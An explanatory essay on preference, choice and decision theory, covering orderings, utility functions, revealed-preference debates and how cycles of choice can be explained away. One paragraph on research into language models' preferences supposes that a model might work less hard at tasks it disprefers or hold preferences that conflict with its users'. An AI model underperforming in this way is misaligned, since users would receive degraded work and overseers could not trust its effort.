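# When an agent's choices show that it has preferences

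## Choices, orderings and the question of preference

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it as more desirable or more choice-worthy. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all use preferences to explain what agents do, and decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should relate to one another. But observers seldom have direct access to an agent's rankings. They have a record of what the agent chose from the options available.

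Suppose a canteen offers two kinds of fruit each day. On Monday a customer takes a fig rather than grapes, and on Tuesday she takes grapes rather than honeydew melon. On Wednesday the canteen will offer figs and melon. Her two choices alone don't show that she will take the fig or that she likes figs best, though most onlookers would bet on the first and probably add the second. She may have tossed a coin on both days, copied the person ahead of her in the queue, or lost her taste for figs since Monday. The bet makes sense if both choices came from a single ranking that still holds on Wednesday. To assume this is to make a claim about a choice nobody has seen her make, and perhaps about her mind as well.

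### The terms

In what follows, a choice is only the act of taking one of the options on offer. The philosopher Adrian Piper calls this act "selecting" in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, to leave open whether every selection reflects a preference.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an agent's preferences using an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options, the agent ticks one of three answers: I prefer the first, I prefer the second, or I regard them as equally desirable. Her preferences are the answers she would give, whether or not she ever thinks about such a form. She need not expect to face a choice between the options. For example, people can have preferences about what they would have done had they lived 3,000 years ago.

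The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard definitions, which start with weak preference and use it to define most of the other terms.

| Term | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | The agent takes one option from those on offer | She takes the fig when she could have had the grapes |
| Weak preference, F ≽ G | She regards F as at least as desirable as G | The fig is as good as the grapes, or better |
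| Strict preference, F ≻ G | F ≽ G, and not G ≽ F | The fig is better than the grapes |
| Indifference, F ∼ G | F ≽ G and G ≽ F | Fig or grapes, it is all the same to her |
| Asymmetry | If F ≻ G, then not G ≻ F | Ranking the fig above the grapes, she does not also rank the grapes above the fig |
| Completeness | For any two options, F ≽ G or G ≽ F (or both) | There is no pair of fruits on which she has no view |
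| Transitivity | If F ≽ G and G ≽ H, then F ≽ H | Fig at least as good as grapes, grapes as melon, so fig as melon |
| Cycle | F over G, G over H, and H over F | Fig on Monday, grapes on Tuesday, melon on Wednesday |
| Ordering | A complete and transitive ranking | Fig first, grapes and melon tied for second |

Completeness is a strong demand, because having no view about two things differs from finding them equally good. The Stanford entry gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is doubtful that an agent should be able to rank those at all. Choices don't reveal the difference, since someone who must take one of two fruits will take one whether she ranks it higher, ranks the two equally or has never formed an opinion. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Theory of Choice* allow for ties by treating an agent's "choice"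 from a menu as the set of everything she might take from it, but someone who watches her choose once sees only one member of that set.

Asymmetry is needed to rule out cycles because transitivity alone does not. Given F ≻ G and G ≻ H, transitivity yields F ≻ H, and a cycle adds H ≻ F. Asymmetry forbids holding both. It follows from the definition of strict preference, since F ≻ H includes "not H ≽ F". Whether a person with cyclic preferences is therefore impossible or just unreasonable is disputed. Asymmetry is easy to confuse with antisymmetry, a condition on weak preference that rules out ties between different options. Orderings as defined here may contain ties.

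Piper uses these terms more loosely. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a "preference ranking" is the result of one pairwise comparison, and an "ordering" is whatever set of relations emerges once the agent has compared all the alternatives. Piper can therefore speak of a cyclical ordering, which is a contradiction on the standard definition.

### Numbers for an ordering

Say the customer takes the fig on Wednesday. Her three choices now fit the ordering F ≻ G ≻ H, and it is easy to find numbers that reproduce it: 3 for the fig, 2 for the grapes, 1 for the melon. In every pair, the fruit she took has the higher number. Economists call such an assignment a utility function, written u, and say that it represents the preferences when

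x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y), for all options x and y.

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the weak preference relation is complete and transitive. The MIT notes construct one by setting u(x) to the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. If an agent prefers the fig to the grapes and the grapes to the melon, the fig gets 3, the grapes 2 and the melon 1.

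Any finite ordering can be represented by giving each option a number equal to the count of options it is at least as good as. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's number is at least as high as y's. If x ≽ y fails, then y ≻ x by completeness. In that case y's count includes everything in x's count, and also y itself, which x's count leaves out, so y gets the higher number.

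Now suppose she takes the melon on Wednesday. To represent her choices as strict preferences, the numbers would have to satisfy u(F) > u(G), u(G) > u(H) and u(H) > u(F). The first two inequalities give u(F) > u(H), which contradicts the third, so no such numbers exist. The counting recipe gives every fruit a 2, which wrongly represents her as indifferent in all three choices. Numbers also can't represent a ranking with gaps. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so assigning them would imply indifference or a preference between options the agent hasn't ranked.

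An agent can choose carefully and still have preferences that form a cycle. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an agent who judges options by three criteria and prefers whichever of two wins on at least two of them. Suppose the customer ranks the fruits, from best to worst, by taste (fig, grapes, melon), price (grapes, melon, fig) and ease of eating (melon, fig, grapes). Each ranking is a consistent ordering, but combining them produces a cycle, because the fig beats the grapes on taste and ease, the grapes beat the melon on taste and price, and the melon beats the fig on price and ease.

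When the numbers do exist, they represent only the order of her preferences. Any other numbers that keep the fig above the grapes and the grapes above the melon would work equally well, such as 100, 2 and 1, or 5, −1 and −17. The values 3, 2 and 1 therefore don't imply that she likes figs three times as much as melon, or that the step from melon to grapes is as large as the step from grapes to fig. Averages are meaningless for the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two pairs of options. One pair has utilities 2 and 4 and the other has 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but now the second pair has the higher average, 5 against 3. Measuring distances between options requires a richer set of preferences, usually preferences among lotteries that have the options as prizes. Even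 then, the numbers can't be compared between people. A customer who loves figs may have the same ranking as one who merely dislikes them less than the other fruit.

### Three questions

An observer who has collected the canteen record can ask three things about it:

- Do the choices fit an ordering?
- Does the agent have preferences that produce them?
- Would it be irrational to lack an ordering?

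*Decision Theory*, by Buchak, distinguishes three uses of the theory, which are easy to confuse because the word "preference" appears in all of them. The descriptive use is mostly the work of psychologists. The interpretive use is to infer an agent's mental states from her actions, and the normative use is to determine what she ought to prefer or do.

We can check whether choices fit an ordering from the record of choices alone, without knowing what goes on inside the chooser. With three options and no ties, there are eight patterns of pairwise choice, of which six match an ordering and two are cycles. People often fail this check. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire about nine holiday packages, which makes 36 pairs and 84 sets of three. Of roughly 1,300 responses, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent had six inconsistent sets. In one set,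 two of the options were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order, and a quarter of respondents were inconsistent over that set. The questionnaire was long and tiring, and no holiday was at stake, so I take these figures as evidence that intransitivity is easy to produce, not as an estimate of how common it is in daily life. Real choices also vary from one occasion to the next, which makes the check a statistical problem.

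Choices that fit an ordering do not establish that there are preferences behind them. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose within each of the three pairs formed from three options has a three in four chance of matching an ordering. A machine that releases whichever fruit comes first in the alphabet always gives fig over grapes, grapes over honeydew and fig over honeydew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* holds that, for machines, plants and institutions, one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice, without claiming that these describe states of mind. (On the rival view that a preference is just a pattern of choice, the gap between choices and preferences is smaller.) An agent may also have preferences that its choices do not always fit. Buchak mentions a person who generally gets up at seven to go running but occasionally sleeps through the alarm.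 We would still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning.

No record of choices, however, can answer the question about rationality. As Piper points out, people would still think transitivity rational even if nobody's behaviour ever conformed to it. Buchak compares the conditions on preference with the rules of logic, which concern whether a person's beliefs are consistent, not whether her evidence supports them. Similarly, an agent's preferences could meet every condition even if her aims were terrible. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think it governs the judgments an agent makes but does not require her to compare every pair of options. Transitivity has more defenders, who often argue that a trader could keep taking money from anyone with cyclical preferences.

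### Predicting, advising, benefiting

An ordering makes prediction simpler, because one ranked list of nine options covers all 36 pairs. A forecaster may not care whether the list describes a mind, as long as the pattern lasts. But the list can fail when circumstances change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. A forecaster who knows only that she chose nothing over the apple would make the wrong prediction for the fuller basket, but a host who knows why she declined would get it right. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues on more general grounds that those who use the theory to describe agents do better to treat the utilities as psychologically real.

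An adviser needs to know more than a forecaster about why a person chooses as she does. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguish three questions: how people decide, how rational people should decide, and how to help people who aspire to rationality but fall short. If the canteen customer's cycle is a mistake, pointing it out helps her; Osborne and Rubinstein observe that people tend to be embarrassed by their intransitivities and to revise them. If she stopped liking figs on Tuesday night, there is nothing to correct. If she has been tossing a coin, the adviser has no ranking to work from.

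Inferring that an agent benefits from getting what she chooses requires further assumptions. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the philosopher Daniel Hausman's conditions for treating choices as evidence of well-being: the person has true beliefs about the options, judges competently what is good for her, and aims at her own good. The first condition fails when someone drinks from a glass without knowing it contains arsenic, and the last fails when a hungry person gives her sandwich to a starving stranger. For such reasons, Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, even where preferences are a useful guide to it.

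Researchers have recently turned to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for the same practical reasons. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them choose one task from each pair and start on it. They treat a preference as a stable disposition to choose, so they can set aside whether the models are conscious. They think these preferences matter commercially and morally because a model might work less hard at tasks it disprefers, its preferences might conflict with those of its users, and they might ground claims about its welfare. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) adds that having a life that can go well or badly seems to require broadly consistent preferences.

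At least one developer already acts on what a model says it would like. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it interviewed the model about its preferences. Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", and the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models, and that such interviews are an imperfect way to learn their preferences because the context can bias the answers.

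## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state of mind

If a preference is a pattern in the canteen customer's choices, a long enough record of those choices displays it. If it is a state of mind that helps cause the choices, the record is only evidence, and other evidence could outweigh it. Economists and philosophers have argued over this since the 1930s, and their answers fall into four groups.

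### Four accounts of preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid demand theory of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists had no accepted way to measure utility, so he started from what consumers buy and placed one restriction on it, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone takes one batch of goods when she could have had a second, she does not take the second when she could have had the first. The axiom is weaker than transitivity. A customer who takes fig over grapes, grapes over melon and melon over fig never reverses herself on any one pair, so her choices satisfy the axiom even though they form a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger axiom that forbids such cycles.

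In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates three things called revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme that produced good tools for deriving utility functions from choice data. The second is the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third and most contested is the claim that preferences are concise descriptions of patterns in choice, which Beck calls behaviourism. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in holding this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he may have changed his own mind.

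The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer revived the radical position in 2008 under the slogan "mindless economics". They held that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. The best argument for their position is its breadth. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and that rats and pigeons choose too. A theory of consistent choice can cover all of these choices even if psychologists don't agree on what produces any of them.

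Mentalists reply that such a theory leaves its own axioms unexplained. A shopper who has a constant ranking and chooses by it will obey the weak axiom, but if there are only choices, it would not be odd for her to take the fig today and the grapes tomorrow. *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur 2011) recounts that the economist Amartya Sen made this objection to Samuelson. Sen also warned against sliding between "preferred" in the sense of "chosen" and "preferred" in the sense of "better for her". Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation, which differs from both senses. The agent ranks the options, as she understands them, by everything she finds relevant, including her moral commitments.

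Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism as ordinary scientific practice. Archaeologists use evidence such as pots and foundations to support theories about how people lived. Economists may likewise use evidence that consists mostly of choices to support theories about minds. On Dietrich and List's account, preferences are as real as electrons, and a state counts as a preference because of its role in motivating action. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

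Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, treats a preference as a disposition, like the solubility of salt. "Salt is soluble" means that it will dissolve in water, which people could know without any idea of ions. Similarly, "Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza" means that Tony, a diner in Guala's examples, will refuse it, given what he believes. The same preference can work through different mechanisms. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. He refused it the first time afterwards because his stomach turned, the second time because he remembered the illness and thought it over, and the third time out of habit.

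The mechanism behind a pattern of choice can also lie outside anyone's head. Guala describes a hiring committee of three who rank three candidates in different orders and vote on each pair. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one, which is the same kind of cycle as in the earlier example of choosing fruit by taste, price and ease. A person who falls into this cycle is using a mental shortcut, and describing her options differently may help, but fixing the committee's cycle requires changing the voting rules. Dietrich and List could reply that whatever plays the role of a preference in the committee is therefore a mental state. Guala thinks this makes the word "mental" uninteresting, because no single science explains the preferences of people, committees and hermit crabs.

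David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett started from the position of an interpreter, who watches an agent and must work out what it believes and wants. Lewis thought that decision theory systematically spells out the consequences of commonplaces about how people believe, want and choose, and that the interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that best fit those commonplaces. Davidson argued that she must work out the agent's beliefs, its desires and the meanings of its words together, using a principle of charity under which she reads the agent as consistent where she can. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by assuming that it acts rationally on them. On this account, an agent's preferences are whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it, which makes it easy to see how anyone could know another's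 preferences. But two interpretations may fit equally well, and then there may be no fact about which one gives the agent's real preferences. Lewis also thought of beliefs and desires as inner causes, so this account can overlap with the view that preferences are states of mind.

### The argument from belief

Hausman's best-known example against behaviourism is Romeo's suicide in Shakespeare's play. Romeo finds Juliet drugged in the tomb, takes her for dead and drinks poison, although she will soon wake. He ranks life with Juliet first, death second and life without her last, and he chooses death because he believes that life with her is no longer possible. But his actual options are to die or to live with Juliet, so an observer who equates preference with choice must conclude that he prefers death to life with her.

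The general argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent chooses depends on her beliefs about the options as well as on how she ranks them.
2. So two agents with different rankings can make the same choice if their beliefs differ, and two agents with the same ranking can make different choices.
3. So a choice fits more than one preference unless we add the beliefs behind it.
4. If preferences were nothing but choices, the facts about an agent's choices would settle the facts about her preferences.
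5. Therefore preferences are not just choices.

Guala illustrates the second step with two pizzerias. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but thinks it is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli as well.

The argument does not apply to Samuelson's own subject, consumer demand, because models of it assume that shoppers know what they are buying. Elsewhere the first premise is part of standard theory, in which probabilities stand for beliefs and utilities for preferences. The argument is weakest where it moves from single choices to whole patterns. If we watched Tony for a year, including evenings when he knew that Vesuvio was open, we would see that he likes it. But to pick out those evenings we must know what he believes. We could try to infer his beliefs from his behaviour, but Guala points out that we would need to know his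 preferences to do so. Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey proved theorems that recover both probabilities and utilities from a rich enough set of preferences among uncertain prospects, which removes the circularity in theory. Even so, someone has to describe the prospects as the agent understands them, and that description already includes some of her beliefs.

### Recent defences of the behavioural view

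Several philosophers have recently defended the economists. Christopher Clarke argues that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so objections that rest on its everyday meaning do not apply. On his account, "she prefers X to Y" means that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available, and those circumstances can include her beliefs. Guala had considered this approach and thought it sensible but self-defeating, because it brings back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to remove.

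Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that the concession is small, because economists need beliefs to describe the options but can still treat preference as choice among the options described that way. The description must fit what the agent believes and include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent came to believe it was present or absent. On a description that meets these conditions, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, which is what he preferred.

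Beck asks why those features belong in the description and others do not. The obvious answer is that they are the ones the agent cares about, but then an economist who lists them has used information about motives. Thoma replies that an economist can discover that news of an important meeting makes someone switch from coffee to tea, even with no theory of why it does. Beck has explained why the test works, but has not shown that anyone needs the explanation to run it. Thoma's reply still leaves economists relying on evidence about beliefs, so it can't defend Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that choices are the only evidence.

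Another objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is the choice. "She took the fig because she prefers figs" would mean only that she took the fig because she took the fig. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little made much the same point in 1949, when he compared revealed preference theory to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the mapmaker worked only from the terrain.

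Others have argued that behavioural preferences can also be causes, on the theory that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first alone would change the second. Beck tests this with an axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If we intervene on the first choice alone, say by guiding her hand to the tea, whatever made her favour coffee is still inside her, and she will still take the coin toss for coffee. So the two choices have a common cause inside her, and the first does not cause the second. A behaviourist who claims that it does would have to deny that anything inside the agent produces her choices.

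This objection is strong against anyone who identifies preferences with particular acts, but weaker against someone who identifies them with the whole pattern of what the agent does and would do, because a change in that pattern would change the act. Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues that such explanations work well when many mechanisms could realise the same preference, when we cannot separate the agent's preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when that environment is itself an important cause. The first condition is also Guala's reason for speaking of dispositions, and a defender who relies on it holds a position close to his.

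Beck also uses Guala's example of two neighbours who don't give money for the Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if he expected others to, and a mentalist can explain this because the regret and the giving would both come from the same preference. A behaviourist could learn from experience that people who express regret tend to contribute later, but she would have no explanation for it.

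Thoma argues against treating preferences as mental states. An economist looking for consistency in her breakfast choices would have to describe the options in great detail: coffee on a morning without an important meeting, with enough milk left, when she isn't pressed for time. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to anything so specific. In her view, they have rough likings, such as for the taste of coffee or for calm nerves, and these combine to produce a choice without first producing a detailed ranking. If so, the preferences in decision theory summarize patterns of choice, because there are no mental states for them to describe.

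Beck replies that a functionalist can call the whole mechanism the preference, whether or not the agent is aware of it, and that attributing a preference is then a substantial claim. Suppose an agent chooses tea before meetings and coffee on days without them. If we observe her only on days without meetings, we might write down a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. This function fits her observed choices perfectly but misdescribes the mechanism, which responds to meetings. However, Thoma includes hypothetical choices in the pattern, and the function gets those wrong too, since the agent would choose tea before a meeting. The example is therefore an objection only to a behaviourist who counts just actual choices.

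That strict version is very hard to defend. An observer who adopts any other version has to find out what the agent believes and make claims about choices the agent has not faced.

### Picking, indifference and having no preference

On all of these accounts except the strictest, an agent can also take an option without preferring it. In their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserved "choosing" for cases in which the agent has a reason to take one option over the other. A shopper who reaches for one of forty identical tins of soup is picking, because she can't take them all, is indifferent among them, and would rather have any one than none. She has a reason to take a tin, but not to take that particular one. Picking is still a choice in the thin sense that covers any taking of an option, and an observer who sees it once can't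 tell it from choosing for a reason.

People must also sometimes choose between two options that they have not managed to rank. Imagine a graduate with two job offers, one to teach (T) and one to nurse (N). She prefers neither, either because she is indifferent between them or because her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers distinguish these cases with a small-improvement test. Let T+ be the teaching job with an extra £500 a year, which she certainly prefers to T. If she were indifferent between T and N, then by transitivity she would prefer T+ to N. If she still has no preference between T+ and N, she was not indifferent between T and N, so her preferences are incomplete.

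The test has two limits. It assumes transitivity, so someone who wants to keep completeness can say that the graduate is indifferent in both comparisons and that her preferences are intransitive. She may also have a complete ranking that she hasn't yet worked out, in which case she hesitates because she doesn't know her own preferences, not because they are incomplete.

Pairwise choices give some evidence of whether the graduate is indifferent or has incomplete preferences. Suppose that she has to take one job from each pair and tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference. If she is indifferent between T and N, she tosses only for that pair and takes T+ in both of the others, so her choices always fit an ordering. If her preferences are incomplete, she tosses for two pairs, T against N and T+ against N. One time in four she takes T over N and N over T+, and since she also takes T+ over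 T, her choices form a cycle. Someone who tossed a coin for all three pairs would also produce a cycle one time in four. A person whose choices form a cycle may therefore still have consistent judgements, though few of them.

Offers to swap give better evidence than forced choices. If the graduate already has the nursing job, she may turn down even the better-paid teaching job, and if she has either teaching job, she may turn down nursing. Behavioural economists usually explain this attachment to the status quo by supposing that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that if preferences changed in this way, we could no longer test many claims about them or judge whether a decision leaves someone better off. He proposes instead that people's preferences are fixed but incomplete.

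### Mandler's dilemma

In *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), Mandler argued that economists defend completeness and transitivity by using "preference" in two senses without saying so. Yasgur reconstructs the argument in detail.

The argument for completeness treats preferences as choices. A graduate who will be unemployed unless she names a job will name one. We can force a choice between any two options this way, by adding a third that is bad enough, so she always has a preference in this sense. The argument for transitivity treats preferences as judgements about one's own welfare. Someone with cyclical preferences will pay a little for each of a series of swaps, until she is back where she started with less money. This harms her only if her preferences reflect what she considers better for her.

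Each argument fails if "preference" is used in the other's sense. If preferences are judgements of welfare, the threat of unemployment makes the graduate choose a job but doesn't make her judge which is better for her. If preferences are choices, hers form a cycle that does her no harm. When forced to choose, she took T over N, N over T+ and T+ over T. A trader who finds her holding T+ hopes to move her to N and then to T, which she considers worse than T+. But she doesn't think N is better than T+, so she can decline the first swap and lose nothing.

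Yasgur thinks Mandler understates the problem. If the threat of unemployment makes everyone's preferences complete by definition, it can't show that reason requires completeness. Harm doesn't prove irrationality either, because a person can lose money through false beliefs without being irrational. These objections apply to the usual arguments for the two conditions, and other arguments may succeed.

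The dilemma is only a small problem for someone who regards preferences as choices described in other words and wants only to predict. She gets completeness from the way she collects her data, at least if the agent chooses the same way each time, and she can test transitivity as a hypothesis. But she has no grounds for calling an agent irrational when its choices are cyclical, which is the same complaint Sen made against Samuelson.

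Guala's dispositions do not guarantee either condition. An agent who tosses a coin between T and N has no settled disposition to take either, however often an observer makes it choose, and the hiring committee's rules give it cyclical preferences. So whether a given agent has an ordering is an empirical question.

Mentalists defend transitivity. Hausman's evaluations are broader than judgements of welfare, since someone may prefer that a stranger have her sandwich, but the trader's argument is easy to adapt, because his victim ends up with something she ranks lower, whatever her reasons. Completeness is much harder for mentalists to justify. Hausman calls satisfying it a "remarkable intellectual achievement" and treats it as an idealisation that is approximately true only for a limited range of familiar options.

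Interpretivists seem best placed to defend both completeness and transitivity on a single reading of preference, because an interpreter can assume that the agent has an ordering as part of making sense of her. This assumption is too strong for completeness. If the graduate tosses a coin, an interpretation that ranks teaching first and one that ranks nursing first fit her behaviour equally well, and the better interpretation leaves the two jobs unranked. Transitivity is more secure, since few interpreters could make sense of an agent who sincerely preferred one job to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But interpretivists assume transitivity from the start, and an interpreter who is free to redescribe the options can read almost any choices as transitive.

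## How a cycle of choices can always be explained away

An interpreter can reconcile a cycle of choices with transitive preferences in two ways. She can say that the agent's tastes changed between choices, or that what looked like the same option twice was really two different options. Sometimes one of these explanations is true. But she can give such an explanation for any choices, and if every possible set of choices fits an ordering, the claim that an agent has one doesn't help us predict its choices.

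### Cyril changes his mind

In the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper imagines a man called Cyril who compares three options two at a time. He chooses F over G at time t1, G over H at t2, and H over F at t3. If he had a single ranking throughout, it was cyclical. But under the principle of charity, an interpreter should look for a consistent reading, and Piper's is that Cyril had changed his mind by t3. He could have ranked the options F ≻ G ≻ H for the first two choices and H ≻ G ≻ F for the third, and both orderings are transitive.

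He need not have changed his mind so thoroughly, because a choice from one pair rules out only half of the six possible orderings without ties. G ≻ H ≻ F would also explain his last choice, and it fits his second. H ≻ F ≻ G would explain his last choice too, and it fits his first. His choices also don't show when he changed his mind, since he could have switched to G ≻ H ≻ F right after t1 and kept that ordering. In all, six sequences of orderings with one change fit his three choices, and another 21 fit with two changes.

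Any series of pairwise choices can be explained in the same way, by assigning the agent, at each choice, an ordering that ranks the option taken above the one refused. In the extreme case, the agent is like Clyde, another of Piper's characters, who changes every priority he has. Piper concludes that no behaviour could ever show that an agent's preferences violate transitivity, so the requirement is vacuous. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* traces the problem to the fact that decision theory restricts an agent's dispositions only at a single time, which Davidson also noticed. Cyril makes only one pairwise choice at a time, so his choices at any single time can't form a cycle.

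We interpret what people say charitably, just as we do their choices. If a neighbour says in May that the bakery opens on Sundays and in June that it doesn't, we assume she has learned something, not that she believes a contradiction. This is sensible partly because we could check, by asking her or walking past the bakery. With Cyril, the only evidence that he changed his mind is the cycle that the change is meant to explain.

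Charitable interpretation can also hide mistakes. If Cyril misheard the question at t3, most observers would say that he chose against his own preference. But a charitable interpreter can always say that he briefly preferred H, and then she can no longer distinguish a mistake from a change of preference. Asking for the whole ranking at once doesn't solve the problem. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper imagines giving Cyril one button for the scale F-G-H, one for H-G-F and one for the circular scale F-G-H-F. If he presses the last, the interpreter can say that his ranking shifted while he was scanning it. Few people could compare more than three or four options at once, either.

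### Holding tastes constant

In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards considered the explanation that a person's tastes had changed between choices. He argued that unless we assume tastes stay constant during an experiment, no experiment on choice can mean anything and the whole theory of choice is empty. He thought this was enough to reject the "quibble" at once.

Piper answers that this doesn't follow. The theory might keep some content if it tried to explain less, and if it can't, we should reject the theory rather than the quibble. Edwards has shown that experimenters need the assumption, but their need for it isn't evidence that it is true. The economist Murray Rothbard thought it was unwarranted. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he distinguishes consistency (having a transitive ranking) from constancy (keeping the same ranking over time) and says that an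 action reveals only part of a person's ranking at that moment. But anyone who agrees with Rothbard can't use a series of choices to test for consistency.

A more modest version of Edwards's reply is better. People's tastes seldom reverse within ten minutes, and an observer can know this before she meets Cyril. Suppose she thinks that one person in a thousand would change his ranking in the required way during a short session, and that one in a hundred has this particular cyclical ranking. If Cyril then produces the cycle, a cyclical ranking is ten times as likely to be the cause as a change of mind. If he had made his choices over ten years, a change of mind might be the more likely cause. So a cycle can be evidence against an ordering, but only given estimates that she didn't get from Cyril's three choices.

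Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, try to avoid the problem by changing what counts as a preference. Their example is a Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs:

| Job | Rank | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Full professor | $5,000 |
| b | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| c | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. takes a over b because the prestige is worth more to him than $500, and b over c for the same reason. But he takes c over a because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. They admit that if a preference is only a particular choice, each choice may come from a momentary ranking that is perfectly rational, and we could never establish anyone's ranking of more than two options. They therefore suggest treating a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, with choices as evidence of it. They would then take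 Mr. S.'s choices as evidence that his ranking is irrational, but would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about a and c after the first two choices.

Piper replies that changing one's mind after each choice is the same as having a series of momentary rankings, so the disposition makes no difference. This is right if choices are the only evidence, because one lasting but irrational disposition and several short-lived rational ones would fit Mr. S.'s three choices equally well. But Davidson and colleagues leave open what else might be evidence for a disposition, including introspection, and Mr. S. has given his reasons. He puts rank first unless the difference in salary is large, and this single policy explains all three choices without any change of mind. Treating preferences as dispositions allows his explanation to be used as evidence, but the explanation itself counts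 against the charitable reading, because an interpreter who insists that he changed his mind has to disbelieve him.

Amos Tversky, the psychologist who ran the best-known experiment on intransitive choice, concedes in a passage Piper quotes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that without replications one can always attribute an intransitivity to a change in taste between choices. His example is a man who wants the basic model of a car at $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. He ends up with a car that costs $2,593, and may now prefer the basic model because he isn't willing to spend $504 on extras. From one visit, we can't tell whether his preferences are cyclical or whether he came to value the extras differently while he was in the showroom.

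Suppose that Cyril faces each of his three pairs twenty times in random order, and always chooses as he did before. If changes of taste explain his choices, his ranking has to change whenever the experimenter happens to offer H with F, and change back in time for the other pairs. That is too much of a coincidence to believe. (Choices that vary more are harder to judge. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.) But replication doesn't rule out every charitable reading, because Cyril may have stable preferences that depend on which option he is turning down.

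### Describing the options more finely

In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Her choices violate a condition related to the ban on cycles, though they don't form a cycle themselves. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call this condition the binariness of preferences. It requires, roughly, that a single ranking of pairs also account for choices from larger sets. No single ranking can put taking nothing above taking the apple when the apple is alone, and below it when there is also an orange.

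The obvious response is that she does have a ranking, but of different options. She ranks taking an apple when other fruit is left above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices, because choices aren't statements that could contradict each other. We also have to know what the chooser is trying to do. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper similarly complains that decision theorists have never settled on a formal meaning for "consistency" in rational choice.

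The philosopher John Broome gives an example with a real cycle in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to sit at home. We can remove the cycle by splitting "staying at home" in two:

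home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ the Alps ≻ home, having turned down the Alps.

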